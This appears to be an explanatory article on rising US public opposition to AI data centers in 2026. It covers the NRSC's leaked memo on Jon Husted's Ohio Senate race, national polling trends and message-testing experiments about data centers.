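# Public opposition to AI data centers and the Senate Republican memo of August 2026

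## Data centers, the Ohio Senate race and what the memo said

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. For years, companies built data centers in the United States with little opposition. In 2026 data centers became an issue in races for Congress and for governor, because technology companies were building much larger ones to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and many people living near the proposed sites did not want them. On 18 August 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, told AI companies in a private memo that this opposition was endangering the seat of Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Journalists obtained the memo within a day.

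### The buildings

Most of what data centers do is unrelated to AI. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) lists storing and processing information, hosting the equipment that connects servers to users, protecting sensitive data and keeping backups. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce new text or images, added a much heavier load. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations over existing text or images, and each answer a model gives takes more calculation. The servers turn electricity into heat, so operators have to cool them, often with water. According to ABC News in *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026), a typical site houses thousands of servers and needs a great deal of land, water and energy, but employs few people in the long run for its size.

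People usually measure a data center's size by the electric power it draws, in megawatts or, for the largest, gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). The industry term for the biggest ones, built by or for companies such as Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI, is "hyperscale".

National totals give a rough idea of the size of an ordinary data center. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's consumption, according to The Conway Daily Sun, and the US Department of Energy expects the share to reach as much as 12% by 2028. The 2023 total equals a constant draw of about 20 gigawatts, or about 5 megawatts for each of some 4,000 data centers. This estimate is crude, because the big sites pull the average up and the count is more recent than the consumption figure, but it shows how much the new projects differ in scale from the old ones.

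The proposed Stratos project in Box Elder County, Utah, is the extreme case. It would cover about 40,000 acres (62 square miles) and might use 9 gigawatts, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, though the power figure is speculative. Running constantly at that level, it would use nearly half as much electricity as all US data centers did in 2023. Some existing sites are already far larger than football stadiums and use more energy than small cities, according to the Associated Press report *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026).

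Axios, which broke the story of the memo in *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026), reported that more than 4,000 data centers were online in the United States and over 3,000 were proposed or in progress. SiliconANGLE gave nearly the same numbers, with about 4,000 running and close to 3,000 planned. The 3,000 figure includes projects that do not yet have a permit as well as those under construction, so it is not a forecast of how many will open.

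Ohio has more than 200 data centers. ABC News, citing the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, ranks it fifth among the states, while *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026) ranks it sixth and says it could gain another 80 by 2030. On 17 August, the day before the date on the memo, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a $1.5 billion investment in the largest of the new projects, a data center in Pike County, in southern Ohio. SB Energy will build and own it, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI called it the biggest data center in America, Signal Ohio reported in *Data centers are animating Ohio politics*, and the plan included one of the country's biggest gas-fired power plants to run it.

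### The candidates and the seat

Husted had never won a Senate election. He was Ohio's lieutenant governor until January 2025, when Governor Mike DeWine, a fellow Republican, appointed him to the seat JD Vance had given up to become vice president. The November 2026 election was for the rest of Vance's term. According to Brookings, Husted had backed tax breaks for data centers as lieutenant governor and promoted them as a great economic opportunity for the state. His opponent attacked him for this record.

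That opponent was Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former three-term senator who lost his bid for a fourth term in 2024 by about four percentage points. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Brown entered the race against Husted on 18 August. That was in 2025, exactly one year before the date on the NRSC's memo. A decade earlier, Brown himself had celebrated Amazon's data center investments in central Ohio, according to WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026).

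The Ohio seat mattered to control of the Senate. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats after the 2024 elections, and a Republican vice president could break ties, so Democrats needed a net gain of four for a majority. Most of the Republican seats on the 2026 ballot were in states that Donald Trump had won, including Ohio, which he carried by double digits in 2024, as Common Dreams noted. A Democrat who had won there three times gave the party about as good a chance as it was going to get in such a state. Losing Ohio would have removed much of the Republicans' cushion, and Axios called the seat "vital" to the party.

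### What the NRSC wrote

The memo is titled "Ohio Data Center Risk" and dated Tuesday, 18 August 2026. It is one page long, according to a New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026). Axios reported that the memo went to "top AI companies", while ABC News reported that it went to AI companies operating in Ohio. Neither outlet named the companies.

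Axios published the first report on the memo on 19 August. ABC News, Signal Ohio and NPR also obtained it, and MPR News (2026) carried NPR's story. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (Zhang, 2026) linked to a copy on DocumentCloud, a site where newsrooms post source documents. The NRSC did not respond to a request for comment for WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried*, and Democrats soon used the leak to raise money. The quotations that follow come from press accounts. Zhang in Truthout and Downs in the Daily Signal printed the same sentences, although the two outlets are far apart politically, so there is little reason to doubt the wording.

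The NRSC opened by calling the race a "dead heat". ABC News reported that this finding came from the committee's private polling; a public Fox News poll the week before had Brown eight points ahead. "The new ingredient (and the new problem) is data centers," the committee wrote, in a line that Downs quotes. It said Brown had made opposition to data centers the centerpiece of the campaign, had turned them into a "de facto opponent", and was doing so "because it works". The committee said that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

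The NRSC gave two kinds of evidence for this, both in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout*. One was the amount of Brown's advertising, which branded Husted the "face of data centers". The NRSC wrote that Brown had put three television advertisements on the air with "more than 6,000 points" behind them, which it described as over a month's worth of messaging at a critical time. These are presumably gross rating points, the unit in which campaigns buy television time. A hundred points buys enough airings for the average member of the target audience to see an advertisement once, so 6,000 points works out at about 60 viewings per person. The figure measures how much advertising Brown bought and doesn't show whether it influenced viewers.

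The other kind was polling. The NRSC's surveys found the data center attack "significantly more effective than traditional messaging", which the committee attributed to the attack giving voters new information on a relevant, emerging subject. Most voters have often heard that a candidate will raise taxes or cut Medicare, but fewer had heard that Husted brought data centers to Ohio. The passages the press quoted give no sample size, dates or question wording, so an outsider cannot tell what "effective" meant or which older messages the pollsters used for comparison.

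The NRSC also saw an opening for Republicans. Zhang reports that it described Americans as "still making up their minds", and it recommended a position to candidates. It claimed that, by "overwhelming margins", people preferred a Republican who would allow data centers only if residents approved them in a local vote and the centers paid for their own power and water to a Democrat who wanted to stop all construction and so lose the AI race to China. *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (Washington Examiner, 2026) prints the full sentence. Both candidates are hypothetical, and the Democrat does not clearly match Brown. His spokesperson told Downs that Ohioans should decide whether data centers come to their communities, which is close to the position the NRSC gave its Republican.

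The committee wrote that campaigns and party committees could not repair the "toxic brand" of a whole sector of the economy. It said the companies that needed the projects had to change how Ohioans saw them by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". Until they did, it said, the issue would continue to dominate the race.

The memo's final argument appealed to the companies' own interests. If Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians around the country would notice, and "they will not go near the next one". If the issue was still as powerful in November, officials everywhere would "treat Ohio as their reason to work against data centers". According to Signal Ohio, the memo closed by saying that the industry would be blamed for such a defeat and that politicians would draw "a cautionary lesson" from it.

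### Five claims

Behind the urgency there are five separate claims, and one could accept some of them and reject others.

1. Data centers have a toxic reputation. This is a claim about public opinion, and the NRSC qualified it by adding that people had yet to make up their minds. A brand can be toxic in the sense that most people dislike it, or in the stronger sense that nothing will change their view. The committee can only have meant the weaker sense, or there would have been no point in writing to the companies.

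2. Attacks based on data centers work better than ordinary campaign themes. This is a comparison between messages, and it rests on the private polling.

3. Data centers were Husted's largest liability. This goes further than the claim about messages. An attack can beat every other attack in a survey and still count for less on election day than the economy, the president's standing or a challenger whom the whole state already knows.

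4. A loss would frighten politicians elsewhere. The NRSC attached a condition to this one: data centers had to "get the blame". So the prediction depends on what politicians come to believe about the result. It could come true even if Husted lost for quite different reasons, and it could fail if data centers did sink him and nobody noticed.

5. The remedy is for companies to change perceptions. Here the NRSC put the problem in how Ohioans saw data centers and the job of fixing it with the firms that build them. This sits a little awkwardly beside its advice to candidates, which was about policy: local votes, and developers who pay their own way.

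### A signal to spend?

The press quoted no explicit request for money from the memo, but several people who read it thought it was meant to attract money. The best informed of them was probably Katie Harbath, who used to work at the NRSC. In a Substack post quoted by Gizmodo, she called the memo "a bat signal to outside groups". According to Gizmodo, she had never seen anything like it.

Outside groups include super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections provided they do not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Because campaigns cannot order advertisements from these groups directly, it has become normal to hint in public at what a campaign needs. Harbath read the memo as such a hint, from a party committee to the technology companies and the groups they fund. Signal Ohio reported that one AI-affiliated committee, Leading the Future, had raised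 $75 million for the year's federal elections, and Gizmodo put its total at $140 million or more.

Harbath's "clearest sign" was a second Axios story, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), published the day after the first. In it, an unnamed Republican operative complained that party groups had spent months raising money from technology companies while holding back resources that could help candidates under attack. The operative singled out the NRSC and asked, "What are they waiting for?" This partly supports Harbath, since it shows that when the memo appeared, Republicans were arguing over who should pay for a defence. But the operative wanted the party's own committees to spend their money, and the NRSC had just written that party committees could not solve the problem. The complaint may be better evidence that the NRSC was trying to shift the cost to others than that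 it was calling in allies.

Others without Harbath's inside experience came to much the same view. The New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer described the memo as a plea for a rich industry to pay for an advertising campaign, and the Washington Examiner wrote that the NRSC was urging developers to spend. Brown's campaign manager told Downs that Husted was begging corporate friends for a bailout. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, took the request at face value but objected to it. Hochul, who had imposed a statewide moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on new hyperscale data centers the month before, told Axios that it was not the Senate's role to tell companies how to market their products.

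On 31 August, twelve days after the leak, Axios reported in *Let data reign* (2026) that Build American AI, an advocacy group with ties to Leading the Future, had $50 million ready to defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The timing fits Harbath's reading but is weak evidence for it, because Axios' first story on the memo had already described technology companies scrambling to put together media campaigns. The group was also launching a new super PAC, Building the Future, to back candidates who shared its agenda. It said it was focusing on issues rather than specific races for now, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That was closer to the NRSC's stated request, a better public image for data centers, than to direct help for Jon Husted's campaign.

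## What opinion polls show

The NRSC did not publish the polls behind its memo, but many other polls were public. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 145 polls on data centers that year by early November. Most of the national surveys found more people against a data center in their area than for one. The size of the gap varied widely, largely because pollsters asked different questions.

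### The main national surveys

The Pew Research Center's first survey on the subject, conducted from 20 to 26 January 2026, asked 8,512 adults whether data centers are "mostly good or bad" for each of five things. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% thought them mostly bad for the environment and 4% mostly good. For home energy costs, 38% answered mostly bad and 6% mostly good, and for the quality of life of people nearby, 30% answered mostly bad and 6% mostly good. More people thought data centers mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

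These percentages look low because they are shares of the full sample. A quarter of that sample had heard nothing at all about data centers, and Pew put the good-or-bad question only to the rest. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) found that among the 6,715 people who had heard at least a little, 53% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment and 50% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs.

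From 2 to 18 March, Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults and asked whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Gallup (2026) found 71% opposed, including 48% strongly opposed, and 27% in favor, including 7% strongly in favor.

Gallup modeled its data center question on one about nuclear power plants that it has asked on and off since 2001, and it asked the same people both questions. Fifty-three percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The highest opposition to nuclear plants Gallup has recorded is 63%, so data centers started out with more opposition than nuclear plants have had at any point in that series. The comparison is slightly unfair to data centers, because the nuclear question describes the plant "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." and most people probably value electricity more than AI.

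In June the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), at the University of Virginia, put almost the same question to about 3,200 adults, asking whether they would favor or oppose "a new data center in your local area" to support AI. About 65% of respondents were opposed, and fewer than one in five were in favor. Those strongly opposed made up 45% of all respondents.

For its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters from 11 to 14 June whether they would support or oppose each of eight things "being built in your community". A data center to power AI came last, with 27% in support and 62% opposed. A nuclear plant had 34% in support and 57% opposed. An Amazon distribution center had 68% support, a traditional factory 67% and a solar farm 66%, so these voters had no general objection to large industrial buildings.

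In August, the polling firm Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for building more data centers, ran a similar comparison. According to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a data center was the least popular of ten kinds of local development among 2,007 adults. When asked about nearby land described as having no other viable use, 49% wanted it left empty and 33% preferred a data center.

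Rasmussen Reports conducted the newest national survey after the midterms, from 15 to 17 November. It asked 1,045 likely voters about a proposal to build a data center in their community and found 57% opposed and 35% in support (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

### How fast opinion moved

Several pollsters asked the same question more than once, which is the safest way to measure a change. The longest series comes from the online pollster Change Research. Its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2025, 51% of registered voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26% opposed it. By December 2025, 36% supported it and 52% opposed it. In April 2026, in a survey of 2,702 voters, about a quarter supported it and 65% opposed it.

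Heatmap Pro, part of the news organization Heatmap, has asked registered voters the same question about a data center near where they live four times. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* gives the May figure as 71%. In August, when 2,045 voters answered, opposition was 75%. Most of the increase in opposition came at least three months before the NRSC wrote its memo.

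These two series are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which runs the Heatmap polls, is an arm of Change Research. Organizations with quite different methods also found a rise in negative views. Pew repeated its January questions from 20 July to 9 August with 10,548 adults. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that negative answers increased on all five questions. The largest increase was on quality of life nearby, where "mostly bad" went from 30% to 49%. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from 16 June to 19 July and found that local opposition had grown by 12 points since its February and March survey (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

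| Pollster | What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change Research | Oppose in local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | Oppose near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Pew | Mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January 2026) | 54% (July–August 2026) |
| Pew | Mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% (January 2026) | 50% (July–August 2026) |
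| Annenberg | Oppose in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Rasmussen Reports | Oppose in their community | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) |

Figures in the table can be fairly compared within a row, but not between rows. In March 2026 Gallup put local opposition at 71%, while the Annenberg survey that ended that month put it at 49%. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer choices. Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer survey. Gallup offered only favor or oppose, and 3% gave no opinion. Comparing Gallup's March figure with Annenberg's summer figure would suggest that opposition fell by ten points, but Annenberg's own question showed it rising by twelve points over those months.

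Heatmap's poll found 75% opposed and Public First's found 46%, although both were collecting responses between 8 and 12 August. Heatmap surveyed registered voters, while Public First surveyed all adults, and 28% of its respondents took neither side.

Many voters also took no side in the poll most favorable to the industry. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May and found that 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The remaining 28% did not choose a side. The 38% in support is hard to reconcile with Change Research's finding a month earlier that only 17% or 18% supported one on property near their homes.

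Even careful work sometimes infers trends from answers to different questions. In the introduction to its June survey, the National Security Institute wrote that polls six months earlier had found a little under half of the public willing to support a local data center, compared with about 20% in its own survey. But Change Research's December poll found 36% support for a local data center and 45% support for building them across the country. Local support did fall, but probably by less than the institute's comparison suggests.

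### Distance

A Stockton University poll of New Jersey residents, reported on 29 October in KYW Newsradio's *New Stockton poll finds most New Jersey residents don’t want a data* (2026), found more opposition to data centers the closer they would be to respondents' homes. Respondents split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers in the nation as a whole, according to Lundry, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the 25-point gap between national and local opposition.

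Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh the* (2026), a second New Jersey poll published two weeks earlier, reports that 62% opposed a data center somewhere in the state, 64% opposed one in a neighboring county and 72% opposed one in their own town or city. The 10-point gap between state and town is slightly smaller than the 13-point gap in the other poll. Eight of those 10 points separate a neighboring county from the respondent's own town or city.

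In a YouGov poll at the end of August, 51% of Americans said building new data centers was bad for the country and 20% said it was good. Nearly two-thirds opposed building one in their community (YouGov, *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026).

Opposition to data centers has risen at every distance from people's homes, which suggests that it is more than ordinary "not in my backyard" feeling, or NIMBYism, the phrase Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* uses. In Change Research's polling, opposition to building data centers anywhere in the United States rose 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026, from 14% to 53%. Opposition to building them locally also rose 39 points, and opposition to one on property near the respondent's home rose 33 or 34 points. Throughout the period, people opposed the nearest sites most.

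Opposition also seems to depend little on where people live. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, said people near proposed sites were as opposed as people far from them. Axios reported that Pew found much the same in April.

In Milltown's best-known finding, only 8% of the opponents surveyed knew of a data center near their home. Axios took this to mean that the opposition wasn't coming from neighbors, but the figure is weak evidence for that because few Americans of any opinion know of a data center near their home. It would have to be compared with the same figure for supporters. It also doesn't measure how many opponents live near a site where a company hopes to build.

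### Party, region, income and awareness

Democrats object more than Republicans, but most polls find that majorities of both oppose a local data center. In Gallup's March survey, 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were opposed. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. Annenberg's summer survey found 69% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 54% of Republicans opposed. In Heatmap's August poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans.

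Republican voters are more favorable to building data centers nationally than locally. In April, Change Research found that 47% to 52% of them supported building data centers nationally, depending on the wording, while 53% to 55% opposed building them locally. Public First found that Republican voters favored building more data centers in America, even to train AI models, by 46% to 24%. A Republican senator who praised the national build-out therefore agreed with much of his party, but he could still lose its voters over a particular site. Husted's record carried that local risk because he had promoted data centers for Ohio.

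The party gap was growing before the election. In Public First's July poll for Politico, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Trump's opposed data centers within three miles of their homes, and opposition had risen faster among Democrats since January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Democratic voters also increasingly saw their party as the one against data centers, according to slides from the firm's later study with ITIF, *The opposition to data centers* (2026). The parties can look more alike in polls that require respondents to either support or oppose a hypothetical local project.

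Gallup found opposition at 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. Each regional figure comes from only part of a 1,000-person sample and has a margin of error of eight points or more, so the order of the four regions is uncertain. The figures give no sign that the Midwest, which includes Ohio, was less opposed than the rest of the country.

Opposition in Gallup's poll varied little with income. It was 71% in households earning under $50,000, 74% in those earning between $50,000 and $100,000, and 67% in those earning more. The Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer rose with income. It was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000, $25,000 for those earning between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for richer ones. About 22% of non-supporters would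 accept only a payment above $1 million. The rebate was hypothetical, so the amounts are best read as a rough sign of how firmly people held their view. On that reading, many opponents could be won over, but few developers would pay that much to a whole county.

Polls are less consistent on age. Gallup found no meaningful difference between age groups, while Annenberg found that 70% of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. In Pew's January survey, younger adults were also more negative.

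People who had heard more about data centers viewed them more negatively. In January, two-thirds of those who had heard a lot told Pew that data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. On the environment, the figures were 63% and 48%. This does not prove that information turned people against data centers, because people who already dislike them have more reason to follow the news. The NRSC believed that Americans were "still making up their minds", and many were. In January, about a fifth or more of Pew's respondents were unsure on most of its items, and Kennedy found many people still unsure or unfamiliar in the summer. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) likewise reported in June that few people claimed to know a lot. But between January and August, as more people formed a view, negative answers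 grew on every item Pew repeated.

### The reasons people give

Gallup polled on data centers again in April and asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Pollution, a category that included noise, was mentioned by 16%. Another 22% mentioned quality of life and 20% mentioned costs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The costs included higher utility bills, which 15% named, Pluribus News reported. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

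The Virginia survey also let people answer in their own words. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Democrats and Republicans both mentioned water and power most, but Democrats mentioned the environment much more often.

Electricity bills rank higher among voters' concerns when the pollster supplies a list. In December 2025 Change Research found 65% of voters "very concerned" about the effect on energy prices, compared with 55% for grid reliability and 51% for other local resources such as water and land. Rising energy bills also came first in Milltown's poll, at 67%, according to Fortune (2026). Lundry reports that 76% of Texas voters told University of Houston pollsters they would expect to pay more for electricity if a data center opened nearby. In an October TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters, paid for by OpenAI, higher electricity bills were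 the top worry at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each and water at 13%.

Part of the disagreement may come from how pollsters sort the answers. Someone who tells Gallup that data centers use too much energy may be thinking of the power bill, but Gallup would file the answer under resources. Timing may matter too, since the TrueDot survey came after months of campaigning about electricity prices. Most people think data centers raise bills, and that belief affects the polls whether or not it is correct.

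The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had Morning Consult ask 2,202 registered voters in July how concerned they were about six possible effects of data centers. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about higher bills, with the same share concerned about deals made without public input and about taxpayer subsidies. The lowest figure was 73%, for industrial noise. Because all six figures fall within four points of each other, they mostly measure a general dislike of data centers and are little help in identifying which worry matters most.

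In Gallup's March poll, opposition to a local data center was linked much more closely to worry about the environment than to worry about energy. Among adults who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who didn't worry. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and cost of energy, 73% to 65%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that Americans had become more worried about AI's environmental effects over the past year.

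People credit data centers with some benefits, nearly all of them economic. Two-thirds of the supporters in Gallup's April survey gave economic reasons, with 55% naming jobs and 13% tax revenue. In January, more of Pew's respondents said data centers were good for local jobs and tax revenue than said they were bad. But by August the share who called them bad for jobs had risen from 15% to 24%, and the share who called them bad for tax revenue had risen from 12% to 21%. In Echelon's June survey, 54% thought it true that data centers create too few local jobs to justify building them, and 28% thought it false. When the Rutgers poll asked New Jerseyans to weigh jobs and tax revenue against electricity use, water use and higher bills, 55% said the drawbacks were greater and 11% said the benefits were.

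### Are data centers a stand-in for AI?

In August Axios reported, as quoted by Common Dreams, that internal polls had convinced AI executives and Republican insiders that data centers had become "a proxy for feelings about AI". Milltown Partners drew a similar conclusion from its own survey, attributing opposition mainly to concerns about AI, big technology companies and economic fairness (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). If that is right, a company could remain unpopular even after solving its water and electricity problems.

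Data centers clearly get less support when they are for AI. In Echelon's list, 35% of voters supported and 53% opposed a data center for searches and video streaming, compared with 27% and 62% for one that would power AI. Public First asked about building more data centers in America and found 42% in favor and 24% against when the purpose was banking, streaming and photo storage, but 31% in favor and 33% against when it was training AI models. Still, a majority of Echelon's voters opposed even the data center without AI, more than twice the share that opposed an Amazon distribution center.

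Change Research found that mentioning AI had a much smaller effect than Echelon did. One version of its April question mentioned AI, and the other described facilities that store and process data. National opposition was 55% with AI and 51% without, and for local sites the wording hardly mattered. Echelon may have found a larger effect because it showed people both kinds of data center in the same list, which invites them to contrast the two. By 2026 many people may also have assumed that any new data center was for AI, even if the question didn't mention it.

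Public First asked the same people about AI and data centers, and found that those who think AI is bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers. They were also more negative about development in general, but the gap was far wider for data centers. The Virginia researchers ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Their report, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), concludes that people judge the other three by the facility's pros and cons, while their view of a data center reflects their view of the AI industry.

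The Annenberg surveys are the strongest evidence against the view that dislike of AI explains the rise in opposition to data centers. While local opposition rose by 12 points, the share of people expecting AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, which is no real change. The share wanting more regulation stayed at 68%. A steady dislike of AI cannot by itself explain a sharp rise in dislike of data centers. It could still have contributed if people who already distrusted AI learned during those months that AI runs in data centers, and so came to oppose them without changing their opinion of AI.

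Annenberg also compared people by how much they used AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, against 29% of the heaviest users. On data centers the two groups barely differed, with 64% and 60% opposed. This is compatible with Public First's result, because using AI is different from approving of it. A person can rely on a chatbot at work and still think the technology bad for society. The Rutgers poll found something similar in New Jersey, where 30% said AI had a good effect on their daily lives and 21% said it had a bad one, while 48% said it was bad for the environment and 12% said it was good.

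Feelings about AI most likely add to an objection that also has local and material causes. Embold's chief executive emphasized the material causes, telling Pluribus News that people were "increasingly tying data center development to the high cost of energy". Resources were also the top worry in Public First's slides, even though the slides emphasized AI.

A broader version of the claim is that people see data centers as a symbol of a system that has stopped working for them. In Milltown's poll, 59% objected to AI's gains going mainly to corporations, and ARI's survey found concern about secret deals and subsidies. Both findings fit the broader claim, but both pollsters asked about AI or data centers directly. A proper test would compare people who generally distrust government and large companies with people who trust them, and see whether the first group is more opposed to data centers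 than to a warehouse or a factory. Neither pollster's published results include this comparison, so the broader claim is plausible but has much less support than the claim about AI.

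## Experiments that test messages about data centers

Polls measure how many people oppose data centers. Pollsters use message tests to find out what would change those people's minds, which campaigns need to know when they write advertisements. The NRSC's claim that the data center attack beat "traditional messaging" presumably came from a private message test. Several organizations published message tests in 2026, and most of them had a stake in the results.

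### How a message test works

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether an advertisement calling Jon Husted the "face of data centers" reduces his support. The pollster recruits perhaps 2,000 Ohio voters and has a computer randomly assign half to watch the advertisement and half, the comparison group, to watch something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question about the Senate race. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, age and everything else. If 46% of the comparison group and 43% of the viewers choose Husted, the best estimate is that the advertisement reduced his support by three percentage points. Asking people whether the advertisement makes them less likely to vote for him wouldn't settle the question, because people are poor judges of their own reactions and many who answer "less likely" were never going to vote for Husted.

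Those three points could still be chance, because with 1,000 people in each group the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 19,000 people per group. Ranking two attacks is harder, because the gap between them is usually smaller than the effect of either one.

The final question in a test also matters, because a Republican who watches the advertisement may come to dislike data centers, and even Husted's record on them, but still vote for him because of taxes or party loyalty. The published tests mostly measured opinions of data centers, and many had no comparison group. Some pollsters asked whether a fact would make people more supportive. Others asked about data centers in general and then about one with an attractive feature, which lets respondents see what the pollster is testing.

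### Ranking the worries

Climate Power, a climate group that backs Democrats, paid for one of the earliest tests, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). The polling firm showed 3,034 people random pairs of concerns about data centers near homes and asked which was worse. Respondents chose higher utility costs for nearby families in 64% of the pairs that included it, pressure on local governments to give up public land or farmland in 60%, and power outages in 59%. They chose air pollution from fossil fuels, the concern closest to Climate Power's cause, in only 51%.

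Making people choose between two concerns separates worries that look alike when people rate them one at a time, as they did in ARI's survey. Utility costs came first among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Every match-up has one winner and one loser, so the average score across all the concerns should be about 50%. All eleven concerns that Blue Rose listed scored above that, so it probably left out lower-scoring ones.

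The test randomized which pairs people saw. It did not compare their views of data centers with those of people who had seen no concerns, so a campaign can use the results to choose which concern to mention but not to estimate how many people would change their minds on hearing it.

### Adding the president's name

The news organization POLITICO and its polling partner, Public First, surveyed 2,093 adults from 16 to 19 January. In *What do people know about data centers?*, Plautz and Marshall (2026) report that half supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. Support was much lower for a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building more data centers. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, 49% supported the plan and 28% supported Trump's push. Among voters undecided about the midterms, the figures were 36% and 15%.

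The second question added both Trump and AI, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of his name. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told POLITICO that both labels probably had negative associations. Public First's August poll with ITIF gives a rough idea of how much AI alone might matter. Among people planning to vote Democratic, 41% supported data centers for banking and streaming, and 29% supported them for training AI models. That 12-point gap, with no mention of Trump, compares with a 21-point gap among Harris voters in January.

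### Attaching conditions to a project

Opinion changed most in the published tests when pollsters described a better project. America Is All In, a coalition that supports climate action, commissioned Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026). In April the firm surveyed 1,003 registered voters, plus extra interviews with groups of particular interest. In the survey, 35% supported a data center in their community and 44% opposed one. When the data center would run on clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters outnumbered opponents by 31 points, a swing of 40 points. When it would have new gas or diesel generators beside it, opponents led by 18 points.

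Clean power also raised the share of people who expected a data center to have a good effect or no effect on their utility bills, from 35% to 53%. In rural counties with contested projects, a majority accepted a clean-powered data center, but support remained lower than in the country as a whole. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) presents the same results to Climate Power, so the two memos count as one piece of evidence.

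Blue Rose had found a similar pattern in its February survey of 5,428 people. Respondents supported a nearby data center running on wind or solar by 53% to 28% and opposed one running on coal or gas by 47% to 31%. Even conservatives, who narrowly supported the coal or gas data center, liked the wind or solar one better.

AI safety rules also reduced opposition, in a poll by a group that favors them. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June about a data center in their community with no AI-specific rules, and 57% wanted to keep it out. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition fell to 38% when the data center came with safety guardrails. Neither the institute nor the sponsor of the clean energy test compared the two proposals. Many respondents may have been glad that someone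 would impose conditions on the developer, whatever the conditions were.

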